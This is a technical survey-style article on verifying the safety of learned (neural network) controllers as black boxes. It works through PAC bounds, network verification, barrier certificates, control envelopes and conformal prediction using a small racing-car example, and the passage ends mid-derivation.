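# Safety analysis of learned controllers as black boxes with unknown nonlinear dynamics

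## The system, the trajectories and the safety question

Black-box safety analysis is a family of methods that use only records of a controlled machine's behaviour to judge whether it will stay safe. Engineers use it when they lack workable equations for the machine and its surroundings, for the program that controls it, or for both. Increasingly, that program is a learned controller, a function (usually a neural network) whose parameters are set by training rather than by an engineer. The analyst records runs of the machine or of a simulation, then tries to draw justified conclusions about unrecorded runs.

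The approach grew out of two older fields. The first is simulation-based testing of cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and aircraft in which software acts on a physical process. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives two practical reasons for testing in simulation. These systems are often too complex for formal verification (a mathematical proof that covers every possible execution), and real-world testing can be too dangerous during development. The second field is data-driven control, which uses measurements instead of a trusted model to design controllers and prove properties about them. One line of that work goes back to a 2005 result by Jan Willems and colleagues about how much a single, sufficiently varied recording reveals about a linear system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for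 Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) puts the literature on formal guarantees without explicit models at a few hundred articles.

Learned controllers are hard to analyse from the inside, which has made the black-box view common. Some methods do use the controller's weights. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried them on a small racing car in *Case Study*, but the methods could handle only about 40 rays from the car's LiDAR, a laser range sensor whose typical scan has 1,081. Even a verified network would be only part of the system, which also includes the controller's surroundings. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers rarely have a model that covers both and accounts for uncertainty, and that simulators are often too complicated to verify directly.

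### A racing car as the running example

One example is a one-tenth-scale racing car from the Roboracer platform, also called F1TENTH, which has to drive around a track without getting too close to the edge. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) simulated this car and counted any state less than 0.5 m from the track boundary as unsafe. Their 70 controllers were all designed by hand. Most followed a planned path, and the rest steered towards the widest gap.

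Other groups have trained controllers for this platform. The one in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) learned in simulation and then drove a real car. It receives full LiDAR scans 40 times a second and outputs a steering angle and a target speed. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) describes a controller with only twelve inputs: the car's speed, its steering angle and ten averaged LiDAR distances.

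The running example applies the 0.5 m rule to a car with a learned steering controller. No single experiment used exactly this car, and its figures are invented unless a source is cited.

### The closed loop as one unknown map

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with any outside disturbance, settles what happens next. For the car, Henzinger and colleagues use five: two position coordinates, the heading, the forward speed and the rate of turning. The environment dynamics f give the rate at which the state changes under a control input u, here the steering angle and throttle. The controller π picks the input from the state, u = π(x). Substituting one into the other gives the closed-loop system in continuous time:

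dx/dt = f(x, π(x))

If f and π are locally Lipschitz continuous (roughly, without jumps or infinitely steep slopes), each initial state leads to exactly one trajectory. Henzinger and colleagues note that neural networks with common activation functions meet this condition.

Sensors and computers operate at discrete time steps, so most analyses use the discrete-time form x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), where f now gives the next state instead of the rate of change. Solving the differential equation from x(k) over one sampling interval, 0.01 s in the simulated car, gives x(k+1).

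With F(x) = f(x, π(x)), a run is x(0), F(x(0)), F(F(x(0))) and so on, and f and π never appear separately. For example, let e be a car's lateral offset from the centre line of a straight track. If steering shifts the offset by u, then f(e, u) = e + u, and a controller that applies u = −0.1e gives the closed loop F(e) = 0.9e. A car that responds twice as strongly, f(e, u) = e + 2u, with a controller half as strong, u = −0.05e, has the same closed loop. The two pairs cannot be distinguished from recorded states, and the difference does not matter for the safety of this car with this controller. It starts to matter once somebody retrains the controller, because that changes F and conclusions about the old F do not carry over.

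Combining f and π into one map works only if the state is complete. A controller that takes LiDAR scans as input acts on an observation y, not directly on x. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) therefore stack the physical state and the sensor readings into one longer vector, which again follows a single unknown map. For the car, this vector has 5 + 1,081 = 1,086 entries, and many methods become impractical at far fewer. If the controller has internal memory, the vector must include that too. If gusts, sensor noise or uneven tyre grip affect the system, the map also depends on a random disturbance w, giving x(k+1) = F(x(k), w(k)).

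### What it means for a run to be safe

A safety property is a function φ of the state that must not fall below zero at any moment of a run. For the car,

φ(x) = (distance to the nearest boundary) − 0.5 m.

At 0.62 m from the edge φ is 0.12, and at 0.45 m it is −0.05. The unsafe set contains every state with φ(x) < 0. The lowest value of φ during a run is the run's margin, and a run fails if φ is negative even once. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), for example, positive values mark the unsafe states.

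A rule that the car must eventually finish its lap is a liveness property, not a safety property. A recording can refute a safety property by showing the bad event, but it can't refute the lap rule because the car might still finish later. Rules about the order and timing of events need a richer language. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic, which gives each run a score that is negative when the run breaks the rule.

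The horizon T is the length of operation to which a safety claim applies. Leaving it out can make the claim meaningless. Suppose the car has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming unsafe at each 0.01 s step, given that it has been safe so far. Its chance of failure is then about 0.6 percent over a minute (6,000 steps) and about 30 percent over an hour.

The reachable set at time k contains every state the system can occupy then from the allowed initial states, and the reachable set within the horizon is the union of these sets up to time T. The system is safe from every allowed initial state exactly when that union does not touch the unsafe set. On a straight track 3 m wide, the toy car with F(e) = 0.9e is unsafe once |e| exceeds 1 m. If it starts with |e| at most 0.6 m, |e| is at most 0.54 m after one step and 0.486 m after two, and the car never leaves the safe region. This calculation is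 short when F is known, but a black-box analyst has only recorded offsets, say twenty at each step, and needs a further argument to cover the offsets in between.

One such argument uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a function's output can change with its input: |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|. Distance to the track boundary has L = 1 with respect to position, since moving the car by 1 cm changes that distance by at most 1 cm. This limits how close the car can get to the boundary between samples. At 2 m/s, the top speed in the overtaking study, the car travels 2 cm in the 0.01 s between readings, so if two successive readings are both at least 0.51 m, the car cannot have come closer than 0.5 m between them.

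That constant follows from the geometry. The Lipschitz constant of F is harder to determine because F is unknown, and errors compound with each step. With a constant of 1.1 per step, two starts that differ slightly could be more than 13,000 times as far apart after 100 steps, which is one second of driving.

The formal problem is then as follows. The analyst has a safety property φ, a set or a probability distribution of initial states, a horizon T, and finitely many observations of an unknown F. The task is to establish something about

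m = min φ(x(k)) over k = 0, 1, …, T

for runs that are not among the observations.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Data from random test runs rarely support an unqualified "m is never negative". The usual result has two probabilities in it. The violation probability is the chance that a new run, with its initial state and disturbances drawn in the same way as those of the test runs, has m < 0. The analysis bounds it by a number ε. The confidence, 1 − β, is the probability that the bound is true, given that a different random batch of test runs would have produced a different answer:

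P(violation probability ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β

The outer P refers to the random choice of test runs. A statement of this form is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the claim is that at most one run in a hundred fails, and that if a thousand teams each repeated the analysis with fresh data, no more than about one on average would state a false bound. Samari and colleagues separate the randomness of the machine from the randomness of the sample, since even a car with no random disturbance gets a probabilistic guarantee if the analyst chose its starting points at random.

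The violation probability also depends on whether it is averaged over initial states. If the car crashes every time from 1 percent of the starting box and never from the rest, its violation probability is 1 percent for a random start but 100 percent for a start in that 1 percent. Ma and colleagues bound the average. Casablanca and colleagues look for a bound that holds from every allowed initial state, which is a much stronger claim.

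Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, give an intermediate guarantee that, from all but a small fraction of the safe states, the system stays safe with high probability at the next step. They limit the guarantee to one step because they consider stronger guarantees over longer horizons generally infeasible when dynamics, disturbances and Lipschitz constants are all unknown. Because these guarantees differ, a reviewer who reads "99 percent safe" needs to know which one the number describes.

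### Three kinds of access

A regulator or outside reviewer often has only recorded logs. Sakano and colleagues designed their method for a regulator who evaluates recorded runs and cannot inspect the controller. The analysis can draw only on the situations in the logs, and the reviewer may not know how the starting points were chosen. Many guarantees also require independent samples, so the reviewer has to count the data carefully. A minute of driving at 100 samples a second yields 6,000 transitions from one state to the next, but they all belong to one run and depend on one another.

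**A simulator that the analyst can restart.** With a simulator, the analyst chooses the initial states and can produce as many runs as the computing budget allows. Corso and colleagues sort search methods partly by what they need from the simulator. Some need only a safety score for each sequence of disturbances. Many others need a simulator that can reset and step forward, and some must be able to start it from any chosen state or replay part of a run exactly. Wu and colleagues explain that repeated runs from the same state show whether the state is dangerous or whether one run from it met a rare, unlucky disturbance. The drawback is that every result concerns the simulated car. Ivanov and colleagues also drove the real one, and found cases in which verification closely matched safe behaviour when the surroundings resembled the modelled ones.

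**Live observation of one run** provides only the states up to the present moment. If the system is a car on a track, the analyst cannot go back and repeat a corner with different tyre grip. But the observations come from the real system under current conditions, and there may still be time to intervene.

### Four tasks

*Bounding the failure probability* produces a figure such as "at most 1 percent of one-minute runs fail", the kind of number that certification and acceptance decisions tend to need. Logs can be enough to establish the bound if the runs were independent and drawn from a distribution that resembles the intended use.

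*Certifying a set of states* means identifying initial states from which the system is safe, or safe with at least a stated probability. Reed and colleagues seek the largest set from which every trajectory reaches a goal while avoiding the unsafe regions. Simulation alone cannot certify such a set, because it gives results only for the starting points tried, and the set contains infinitely many. Extending those results to neighbouring points usually relies on an assumption about F, such as a known Lipschitz constant.

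*Finding a failure*, or falsification, is a search for one run with m < 0. For the car, that might be a run in which entry speed and a patch of low grip together push it to 0.4 m from the wall. One such run proves, without any statistics, that the system that produced it can fail. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the algorithm may have missed a failure. Most searches need a simulator. Engineers often want to find the most likely failure, because a crash that takes five freak gusts in a row doesn't help them much in deciding what to repair.

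In *warning during operation*, a monitor takes the latest states of the current run, predicts the next few and raises an alarm if φ is about to turn negative, so that a backup controller can take over. Henzinger and colleagues also use "horizon" for how far ahead the monitor predicts. In one of their settings this horizon is 50 steps, or half a second, in which a car at 2 m/s covers one metre.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats all four tasks within a common framework. An analyst may well need several of them for the same car: a search for failures while the controller is still changing, a bound or a certificate once the controller is fixed, and a monitor while the car is driving.

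## Deciding how much of the system to treat as unknown

Before collecting data, an analyst has to decide which parts of the closed loop to describe with equations and which to leave unknown. Leaving out accurate knowledge, such as the car's steering geometry, makes the result weaker, but relying on a false assumption, such as a tyre model that doesn't hold on a dusty floor, can make the result wrong. Care in the later steps won't correct that error.

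Four starting points cover most cases:

| What the analyst knows | Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | Statistics on whole runs | A bound on failures among new runs drawn like the recorded ones | Many independent runs; no claim about other conditions |
| The controller's weights | Network verification | Limits on the controller's outputs, none on the car's motion | Somebody still has to supply a dynamics model |
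| Dynamics and controller, but not how disturbances are distributed | A barrier certificate fitted to disturbance samples | A safety probability for every start in a computed set | Trustworthy equations; the set may turn out empty |
| Everything | Reachability analysis or logical proof | Safety from every allowed start, in the model | Heavy computation or a hand-guided proof; model error |

### Bounding the outputs of a known network

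Knowing the weights allows an analyst to limit what the controller can do over a whole region of states, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one widely used verifier does it. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple bent function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number h, the verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines:

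s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any slope s from 0 to 1.

It then works backwards through the layers, replacing the nonlinear activation functions with linear bounds, until it has linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output as functions of the input.

The toy car from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. Its controller u = −0.1e can be written as a network with two ReLUs, u = −0.1·ReLU(e) + 0.1·ReLU(−e). For offsets between −0.6 and 0.6 m and s = 0.5, the enclosing lines give

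−0.1e − 0.03 ≤ u ≤ −0.1e + 0.03.

Substituting this into the dynamics f(e, u) = e + u puts the next offset between 0.9e − 0.03 and 0.9e + 0.03, so the car is at most 0.57 m from the centre line, compared with an exact limit of 0.54 m. Repeating the calculation shrinks the interval by 5 percent a step, which proves that the car never leaves the track.

The proof works because the bounds on u are still written in terms of e. If the verifier had passed on only the range of the steering, −0.06 to 0.06 m, an offset of up to 0.6 m could become 0.66 m after one step. The computed interval would grow by 10 percent a step and cross the 1 m limit at the sixth step, although the real car is heading for the centre line. When bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region and treats each piece separately. Here a single cut at e = 0 is enough to recover the exact 0.54 m, because both ReLUs are linear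 within each half. Larger problems need far more cuts, and Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

The analysis above used f. With the same network weights, the bounds on u also hold for a car that responds 25 times as strongly to steering, f(e, u) = e + 25u, but its closed loop is F(e) = −1.5e. From 0.6 m, this car swings to −0.9 m and then to 1.35 m, leaving the safe part of the track in two steps. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, make the general point that analysing a network alone cannot justify the safety of the system it controls, because that analysis omits the feedback through the physical world.

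An analyst who has the controller's weights but no equations for the car's dynamics therefore needs a model of the car. One option is to fit a second neural network to driving data and analyse the two networks together, which the method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) allows. The resulting proof applies to this surrogate model, so the analyst still has to bound the difference between it and the car.

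### When everything is modelled

Verification tools can fail to produce a result even when the system's equations are fully known. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The paper's own tool, CLIPPER, produced a result on ten. It certified six of the eight systems that met their specification and computed reachable sets for the four that did not. The next best tool produced results on eight. No tool produced a result for a 12-variable quadrotor or for a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables, so the number of variables is not the only source of difficulty.

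CLIPPER was often fast when it succeeded. A cruise-control problem took half a second, though one navigation problem took over 14 minutes. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and may touch the unsafe set when no real trajectory does. The certificates also apply to a simplified version of each model, in which the state moves in a straight line during each time step.

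If the model includes probabilities for the disturbances, the result can also be a probability. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2023) bounded the outputs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and combined those bounds with a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion.

### Known equations, unknown disturbances

Often the equations are good but nobody knows how gusts or sensor noise are distributed. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume a known map f(x, d) and M independent samples of the disturbance d. From these they compute a barrier certificate, a function h of the state with two properties:

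- h(x) ≤ 0 at every state outside the safe set that the system could reach in one step
- h(f(x, d)) ≥ γ·h(x) for every safe state x and every sampled d, with γ a fixed number between 0 and 1

If h is positive now, it is still positive after any of the sampled disturbances, so the system is still safe. To cover disturbances outside the sample, they require h to be linear in its m adjustable coefficients and take

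M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m).

Then, with confidence 1 − β, a system that starts in any state where h is positive stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, where ε is the chance of a violation in a single step.

The distinction greatly increases the data needed over long horizons. With m = 20 and β = 0.001, showing that the car stays safe for one minute, or 6,000 steps, with probability 99 percent requires an ε of about 1.7 in a million and an M of about 32 million. At 100 samples a second, that is roughly 89 hours of driving. A pure black-box analysis could bound the failure probability at 1 percent, with the same confidence, from about 690 independent one-minute runs without a failure, which take under 12 hours. However, that bound is an average over random starting states, whereas the barrier certificate's bound holds for each starting state in its set.

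Knowing f also removes the need for a Lipschitz constant in advance, which, according to Wu, Wagner and colleagues, comparable barrier methods for random systems with unknown dynamics require. Their method does require disturbances that are independent from one step to the next, which is doubtful for a car because a dusty patch of floor lasts for many steps. Their worked examples use polynomial maps, which suit the available solvers, but f has to include the controller, and a neural network is not a polynomial. Finally, h may not be positive anywhere, in which case the procedure certifies nothing.

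### Proved envelopes around an unopened controller

A control envelope is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, together with a proof that any controller obeying it keeps the system safe. The proof concerns the rule, so it can be finished before anyone trains a controller.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved an envelope safe for a car in a single motorway lane. They used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix software decisions with differential equations. The main condition for a car following another is that it must be able to stop behind the point where the leader would stop under full braking. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the follower can count on braking at 5 m/s², and the leader might brake at 8 m/s². The follower needs 90 m to stop and the leader 56.25 m, so the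 gap between them must exceed 33.75 m. To hold its speed until its next decision half a second later, the follower needs another 15 m. The proof shows that whenever the condition holds at one decision, it still holds at the next, so the guarantee has no time limit.

Software converts the proved envelope into a formula that accepts or rejects each proposed action based on the current state, while still treating the controller as a black box. Prebet and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained in a public motorway simulator. When the car ahead made emergency stops, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs on its own and in none with a monitor that replaced each rejected action with braking.

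If the controller's network can be inspected, the same formula becomes a specification that the network's output must satisfy in every state the proof covers. Network verification alone can establish this, because the envelope's proof already accounts for the dynamics. Teuber and colleagues did this for eight aircraft collision-avoidance networks facing an intruder in level flight. They proved two safe for unlimited time and found thousands of regions of unsafe behaviour in each of the other six. In one case, a network issued a descend instruction to a climbing pilot, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The networks had 270 ReLUs each and were the largest the group had verified.

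An envelope is reliable only if its model of the surroundings is accurate. In the motorway simulator's default configuration, the "brake" command lowers a target speed instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to that car, so Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with a different set of actions.

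### Statistics for the sensor, equations for the rest

Cameras and LiDAR are usually the hardest part to model, while the motion of a small vehicle may be fairly well understood. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) divides the system accordingly and assumes that the dynamics and controller are known. It models the output of the perception network between them as the true value of some quantity, such as the distance from a reference path, plus an unknown error.

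The method first cuts the state space into boxes and records the largest perception error of each run in each box. Conformal prediction then uses the sorted errors to set a limit on a new run's error in each box. If 1,000 runs all cross a given box and an allowed miss rate of 5 percent is shared equally among nine boxes, the limit for that box is the fifth-largest error. The miss rates add up to at most 5 percent, so a new run stays within every limit with probability at least 95 percent. The method then applies ordinary worst-case reachability analysis, using those limits as bounds on the sensor noise. A new run therefore stays inside the computed sets with at least the same probability.

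One of their two tests simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a single corner. The car had 21 LiDAR rays and a hand-written steering rule, and the horizon was 50 steps, or five seconds. From 2,000 calibration runs, they proved at the 95 percent level that the car stays at least 21 cm from the walls. An earlier method, which varies the error limits by time instead of place, guaranteed 20 cm. The verification took about 211 hours. In the other test, a camera-guided, underpowered car climbed a hill. Varying the limits by place made the reachable sets about a fifth smaller in total but raised verification time from 48 to 256 hours.

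A result of 21 cm would not show whether the car in the running example ever breaks the 0.5 m rule by coming within that distance. Geng and colleagues argue that using the known dynamics gives tighter sets than using data alone. That is plausible, but their experiments don't measure the advantage, because the earlier method in their comparison used the same equations. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about both the data and the dynamics. It can fail if lighting or surfaces differ from those in the calibration runs, or if the tyres slip, which the car model does not include.

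### The case for and against the black box

The strongest practical argument for treating everything as unknown is scale. The 690 runs in the earlier comparison would be enough for a controller of any size with any number of state variables, whereas proofs that cover a network's whole operating range are still limited to a few hundred neurons. Another reason is that a supplier may refuse to hand over the weights. Some components also have no usable model. Geng and colleagues note that physics-based sensor models miss effects such as reflected LiDAR rays, and they question whether learned image generators can stand in for the real surroundings. Finally, unlike simulator runs, runs of the real car include the effects of its real tyres, so the analysis adds no modelling error of its own.

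The drawback of a black-box analysis is that it supports a weaker kind of claim. The claim covers only runs drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, so it can be true of a controller with many failures. Prebet and colleagues retrained their motorway network with more emergency stops, and it then completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car without a crash. Verification of the same network still found 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. Both findings are correct, because the 1,000 starts missed the regions where the network fails. Only the verification, which examined the network's internals, searched for those regions.

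A strict black-box analysis also leaves out common knowledge, such as the fact that a car cannot jump sideways or that two nearly identical starting states usually lead to similar runs. Even partial knowledge, for example that the dynamics are monotone or polynomial, can justify extending a conclusion from tested states to untested ones.

### The choice for the racing car

For the car with the learned steering controller, the sensible choice is to treat the closed-loop map F as unknown and keep the few undisputed facts. The white-box methods that Ivanov and colleagues tried could handle far fewer LiDAR rays than this controller reads. A one-minute run has 6,000 steps, compared with at most 50 in the verification benchmarks. Equations that leave out tyre slip are least reliable at racing speed, where the safety question matters.

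The mixed approach doesn't fit either, because it needs a perception network that outputs a quantity the analyst can compare with its true value. A controller trained to turn scans directly into steering commands has no such intermediate output. If the team rebuilt the controller to estimate the car's offset before steering, and drove the car slowly enough to avoid slip, the mixed approach might be worth the hundreds of hours of computation.

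The map of the track, the top speed and the sampling interval are undisputed, and they are enough to compute φ from a recorded position and to bound how close the car can get to the edge between two readings. The team could also add a monitor based on a proved braking envelope without examining the controller's internals. But a monitor that sometimes takes over the brakes changes F, just as retraining does, so the team would have to collect new runs.

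## Stating the assumptions and collecting the trajectories

If the closed-loop map F is unknown, the analyst has only the recordings and whatever assumptions connect them to unrecorded runs. Without assumptions, the data support no conclusion about a state the car has never visited.

### Two systems with the same data

Any finite set of recorded states misses some small ball of allowed starting states, and more runs shrink this ball but never remove it. Let F be a safe system, and let G equal F outside the ball but send every state inside it to an unsafe state. F and G produce the same recordings, but only F is safe.

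In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) call a starting state safe only if the system stays safe from there under every map that fits both the data and the prior assumptions. Without prior assumptions, no untried starting state qualifies, because some map that fits the data always leads from it to an unsafe state.

The toy car shows how an assumption helps. Suppose an analyst places it at 13 offsets, 10 cm apart, from −0.6 to 0.6 m, and records the next offset each time. The readings fit F(e) = 0.9e, so 0.5 m leads to 0.45 m and 0.6 m to 0.54 m. Between those two starts, the true map could still peak and send a car at 0.55 m past the 1 m limit. The fit gives 0.495 m there, so the deviation D would have to be at least 0.505 m, and build up and disappear within ρ = 0.05 m on either side. That requires a slope of about D/ρ, or 10.

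If the analyst knows that the map has a Lipschitz constant L of 2, the peak can't be higher than 0.495 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.595 m. The other gaps allow less, so a car that starts within 0.6 m of the centre line stays there forever. But L rules out a deviation of size D only in balls with a radius smaller than about D/L, which is 25 cm here. A wider gap could contain a failure, and if the map has jumps, any gap could. Ornik (2019), in *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, notes that a loose bound on L is enough and may come from basic physics.

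A probabilistic claim can allow for the hidden ball by counting it towards the violation probability. If 1 percent of random starts fall in the ball, the 690 independent runs from the earlier comparison would all miss it with a probability of only about one in a thousand. This approach requires independent runs and a known sampling distribution, but not smoothness.

### The assumptions, and what could refute them

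| Assumption | What it allows | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are independent | Counting each run as one sample | Correlation between successive runs |
| Starts and disturbances follow a declared distribution | Interpreting the violation probability | Logged starts that don't fit the declaration |
| The analyst can restart the system | Choosing starts and repeating them | Scatter in the measured starting state |
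| The record contains the full physical state | Predicting from the current state | Different outcomes from the same recorded state |
| No hidden memory affects the system | Ignoring how the system got there | Past states that improve predictions |
| The dynamics do not change | Pooling runs from different days | A difference between early and late runs |
| F has Lipschitz constant L | Extending results to nearby states | Two transitions with a slope above L |
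| No violation occurs between readings | Computing the margin from the log | A faster recording that shows a violation |

Data can refute each of these assumptions but cannot prove any of them. The smoothness assumption can be tested only if the analyst states a specific constant, because no finite data set can refute the claim that some constant exists. Two transitions can be enough to refute L = 2, for example.

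### Independent runs from a declared distribution

Runs are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the others. If a team completes 690 runs in one afternoon on the same dusty floor, those runs are closer to one observation than to 690 for questions about floors in general. In a simulator, a common mistake that breaks independence is using the same random seed twice.

One check of independence is to compute the correlation between the margins of consecutive runs, which should usually lie within about ±0.06 for 1,000 independent runs. This can detect a battery that gradually runs down, but not the dusty floor, which affects every run equally.

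The violation probability is defined relative to the sampling distribution. Wu and colleagues draw states uniformly from the safe set, so their result describes a share of the set's volume. Their theory also works for other distributions. If the car fails from every state in the outer 5 percent of the starting box and nowhere else, uniform testing gives a violation probability of 5 percent. If 20 percent of race-day starts fall in that part of the box, the car will fail in 20 percent of races. The analyst can compare logged starts with the declared distribution, but can't tell from the test data whether that distribution matches future use.

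### Restarting the system

Each independent sample needs its own run. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) warns that this can mean millions of runs, which usually requires a simulator.

Samari and colleagues describe two alternatives to random starts. The first is a grid of starts combined with a Lipschitz constant. This can give a non-probabilistic guarantee for a system without random disturbances, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The second is a single varied recording, which can be enough if the analyst knows the form of the equations but not the coefficients. For a linear system with five state variables and two inputs, that recording could be as short as seven steps. Lavaei extends the idea to polynomial systems with random noise, using several recordings, a list of candidate terms and bounds on the noise's mean and covariance.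 Neither version covers a neural network steering a car with slipping tyres, because that system is neither linear nor polynomial.

A real car also can't jump to whatever state the analyst wants to test. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), the system must travel to each new test state along a safe path, so the method assumes a known safe set to start from. Ahmadi and colleagues choose each starting state so that every map still consistent with the data keeps the system safe. For a linear system with n state variables, their one-step method either learns the dynamics from at most n starting states or proves that safe learning is impossible. But each starting state depends on earlier results, so these states can't serve as independent samples in a failure bound.

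The team can test the restart by repeating one start, say twenty times, and measuring where the car actually is and what it does next. Lavaei suggests estimating the noise from repeats with identical starts and inputs, since only the noise should differ between them. If the tyre temperature also differs, the estimate will include its effect.

### A complete state and no hidden memory

Suppose the toy controller averages the last two offsets, u(k) = −0.05(e(k) + e(k−1)). A car at 0.4 m then moves to 0.355 m if it came from 0.5 m, but to 0.365 m if it came from 0.3 m. If the log holds only the current offset, no single map F gives both moves, so the state must also include the previous offset. Similarly, a recurrent neural network carries internal values from one step to the next, so the state must include those values, and each restart must reset them.

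The analyst can look for hidden variables by searching the log for nearly identical states and comparing the states that followed. If the system is random, these will differ even without hidden variables, so the better test is whether knowing earlier states as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next. Neither test will find a variable that stayed constant throughout the recordings.

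How much of this matters depends on the method. Methods that only count failed runs need an accurate φ, but the log can omit the controller's memory. Methods that analyze transitions between states need the whole state, and Ornik assumes perfect observation of it at all times.

Sometimes even φ is hard to observe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) considers a robot that may spill a bottle, and sets the alarm threshold using runs that ended in a spill. A method like this needs a reliable way to detect spills during data collection, even if the robot won't have one later. For the racing car, a 5 cm error in the position estimate could make a violation at 0.48 m look like a pass at 0.53 m.

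### Contact, mode switching and drift

Contact breaks the smoothness assumption. A 1 mm difference in the car's position can decide whether a wheel clips a raised seam in the floor. Suppose the impact changes the car's sideways speed by 0.5 m/s within one step. If two starts are 1 mm apart and only one leads to the wheel clipping the seam, the slope between them is 500. If they are 0.1 mm apart, it is 5,000. A slope that keeps growing as the starts move closer together suggests a jump. Contact with the wall doesn't matter because the run has already failed by then.

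Mode switching can break both the assumption that F is smooth and the assumption that the state is complete. For example, a supervisory program might slow the car when a wall is less than 0.8 m away. The speed command jumps at 0.8 m, so F isn't smooth there. To avoid rapid switching, the program might return to normal speed only at 1 m. A car at 0.9 m could then be in either mode, so the state is also incomplete unless the log includes the mode.

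Disturbances add to the compounding of errors, so even a correct Lipschitz constant may be of little use over a long horizon. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) assumes known constants L_x for the state and L_w for the disturbance. If disturbances can differ by at most D_w, two runs from the same start are no further apart after t steps than

L_w · D_w · (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(t−1)).

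If L_w · D_w is 1 mm and L_x is 0.9, the runs never differ by more than 1 cm. If L_x is 1.1 instead, the bound is 16 mm after ten steps and 138 m after a hundred, which is useless on an indoor track. A later section covers the further problems of estimating such constants from data.

The dynamics can also change during data collection, for example as the tyres wear. Repeating one reference start every fifty runs would reveal this. Driving the other starts in random order keeps the runs on worn tyres from clustering in one part of the starting box. A checksum of the weights file is a more reliable way to detect changes in the controller than any driving test. None of these checks covers changes after testing, such as a new track surface.

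### Violations between two readings

A car can cross the 0.5 m limit and return between two readings. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a bound on speed, the same idea that gave the 0.51 m threshold for the racing car at 2 m/s and 100 readings a second. For a top speed v and an interval Δt, both readings must be at least 0.5 m + v·Δt/2 to rule out a crossing between them. For the racing car, the threshold rises to 0.6 m at ten readings a second, and to 1 m if the logger loses half a second of data.

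If the hardware doesn't guarantee a top speed, a sparse log will tend to underestimate it. A car that weaves from side to side twice a second appears to drive straight if the log records its position every half-second. Alvarez and colleagues also record the calibration runs at a high rate, measure how much the estimated top speed drops when they thin out the readings, and add an allowance for what even the fast recording may have missed. The allowance is valid if the fast recording tends to miss less speed than the thinning removed. One of their methods also requires the times of the readings to be independent of the car's motion, which is false if the logger drops out mostly in tight corners.

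### Why 6,000 time steps are not 6,000 samples

The steps of a run depend on one another, since each position of the car is within 2 cm of the one before. Conformal prediction normally requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the data would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs satisfy this, but the steps within a run don't, because shuffling them would put consecutive positions far apart on the track. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) calls treating prediction errors along a run as exchangeable "generally unjustified".

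The damage depends on how quickly the system forgets its past, a property called mixing. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, quantify it for a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour doesn't drift. Their coefficient β(τ), unrelated to the β in a confidence level, measures how much the series still depends on its past after a gap of τ steps. If a region computed from n steps is supposed to contain the next value with probability 1 − α, the true probability is at least

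1 − α − τ/(n + 1) − 2β(τ)

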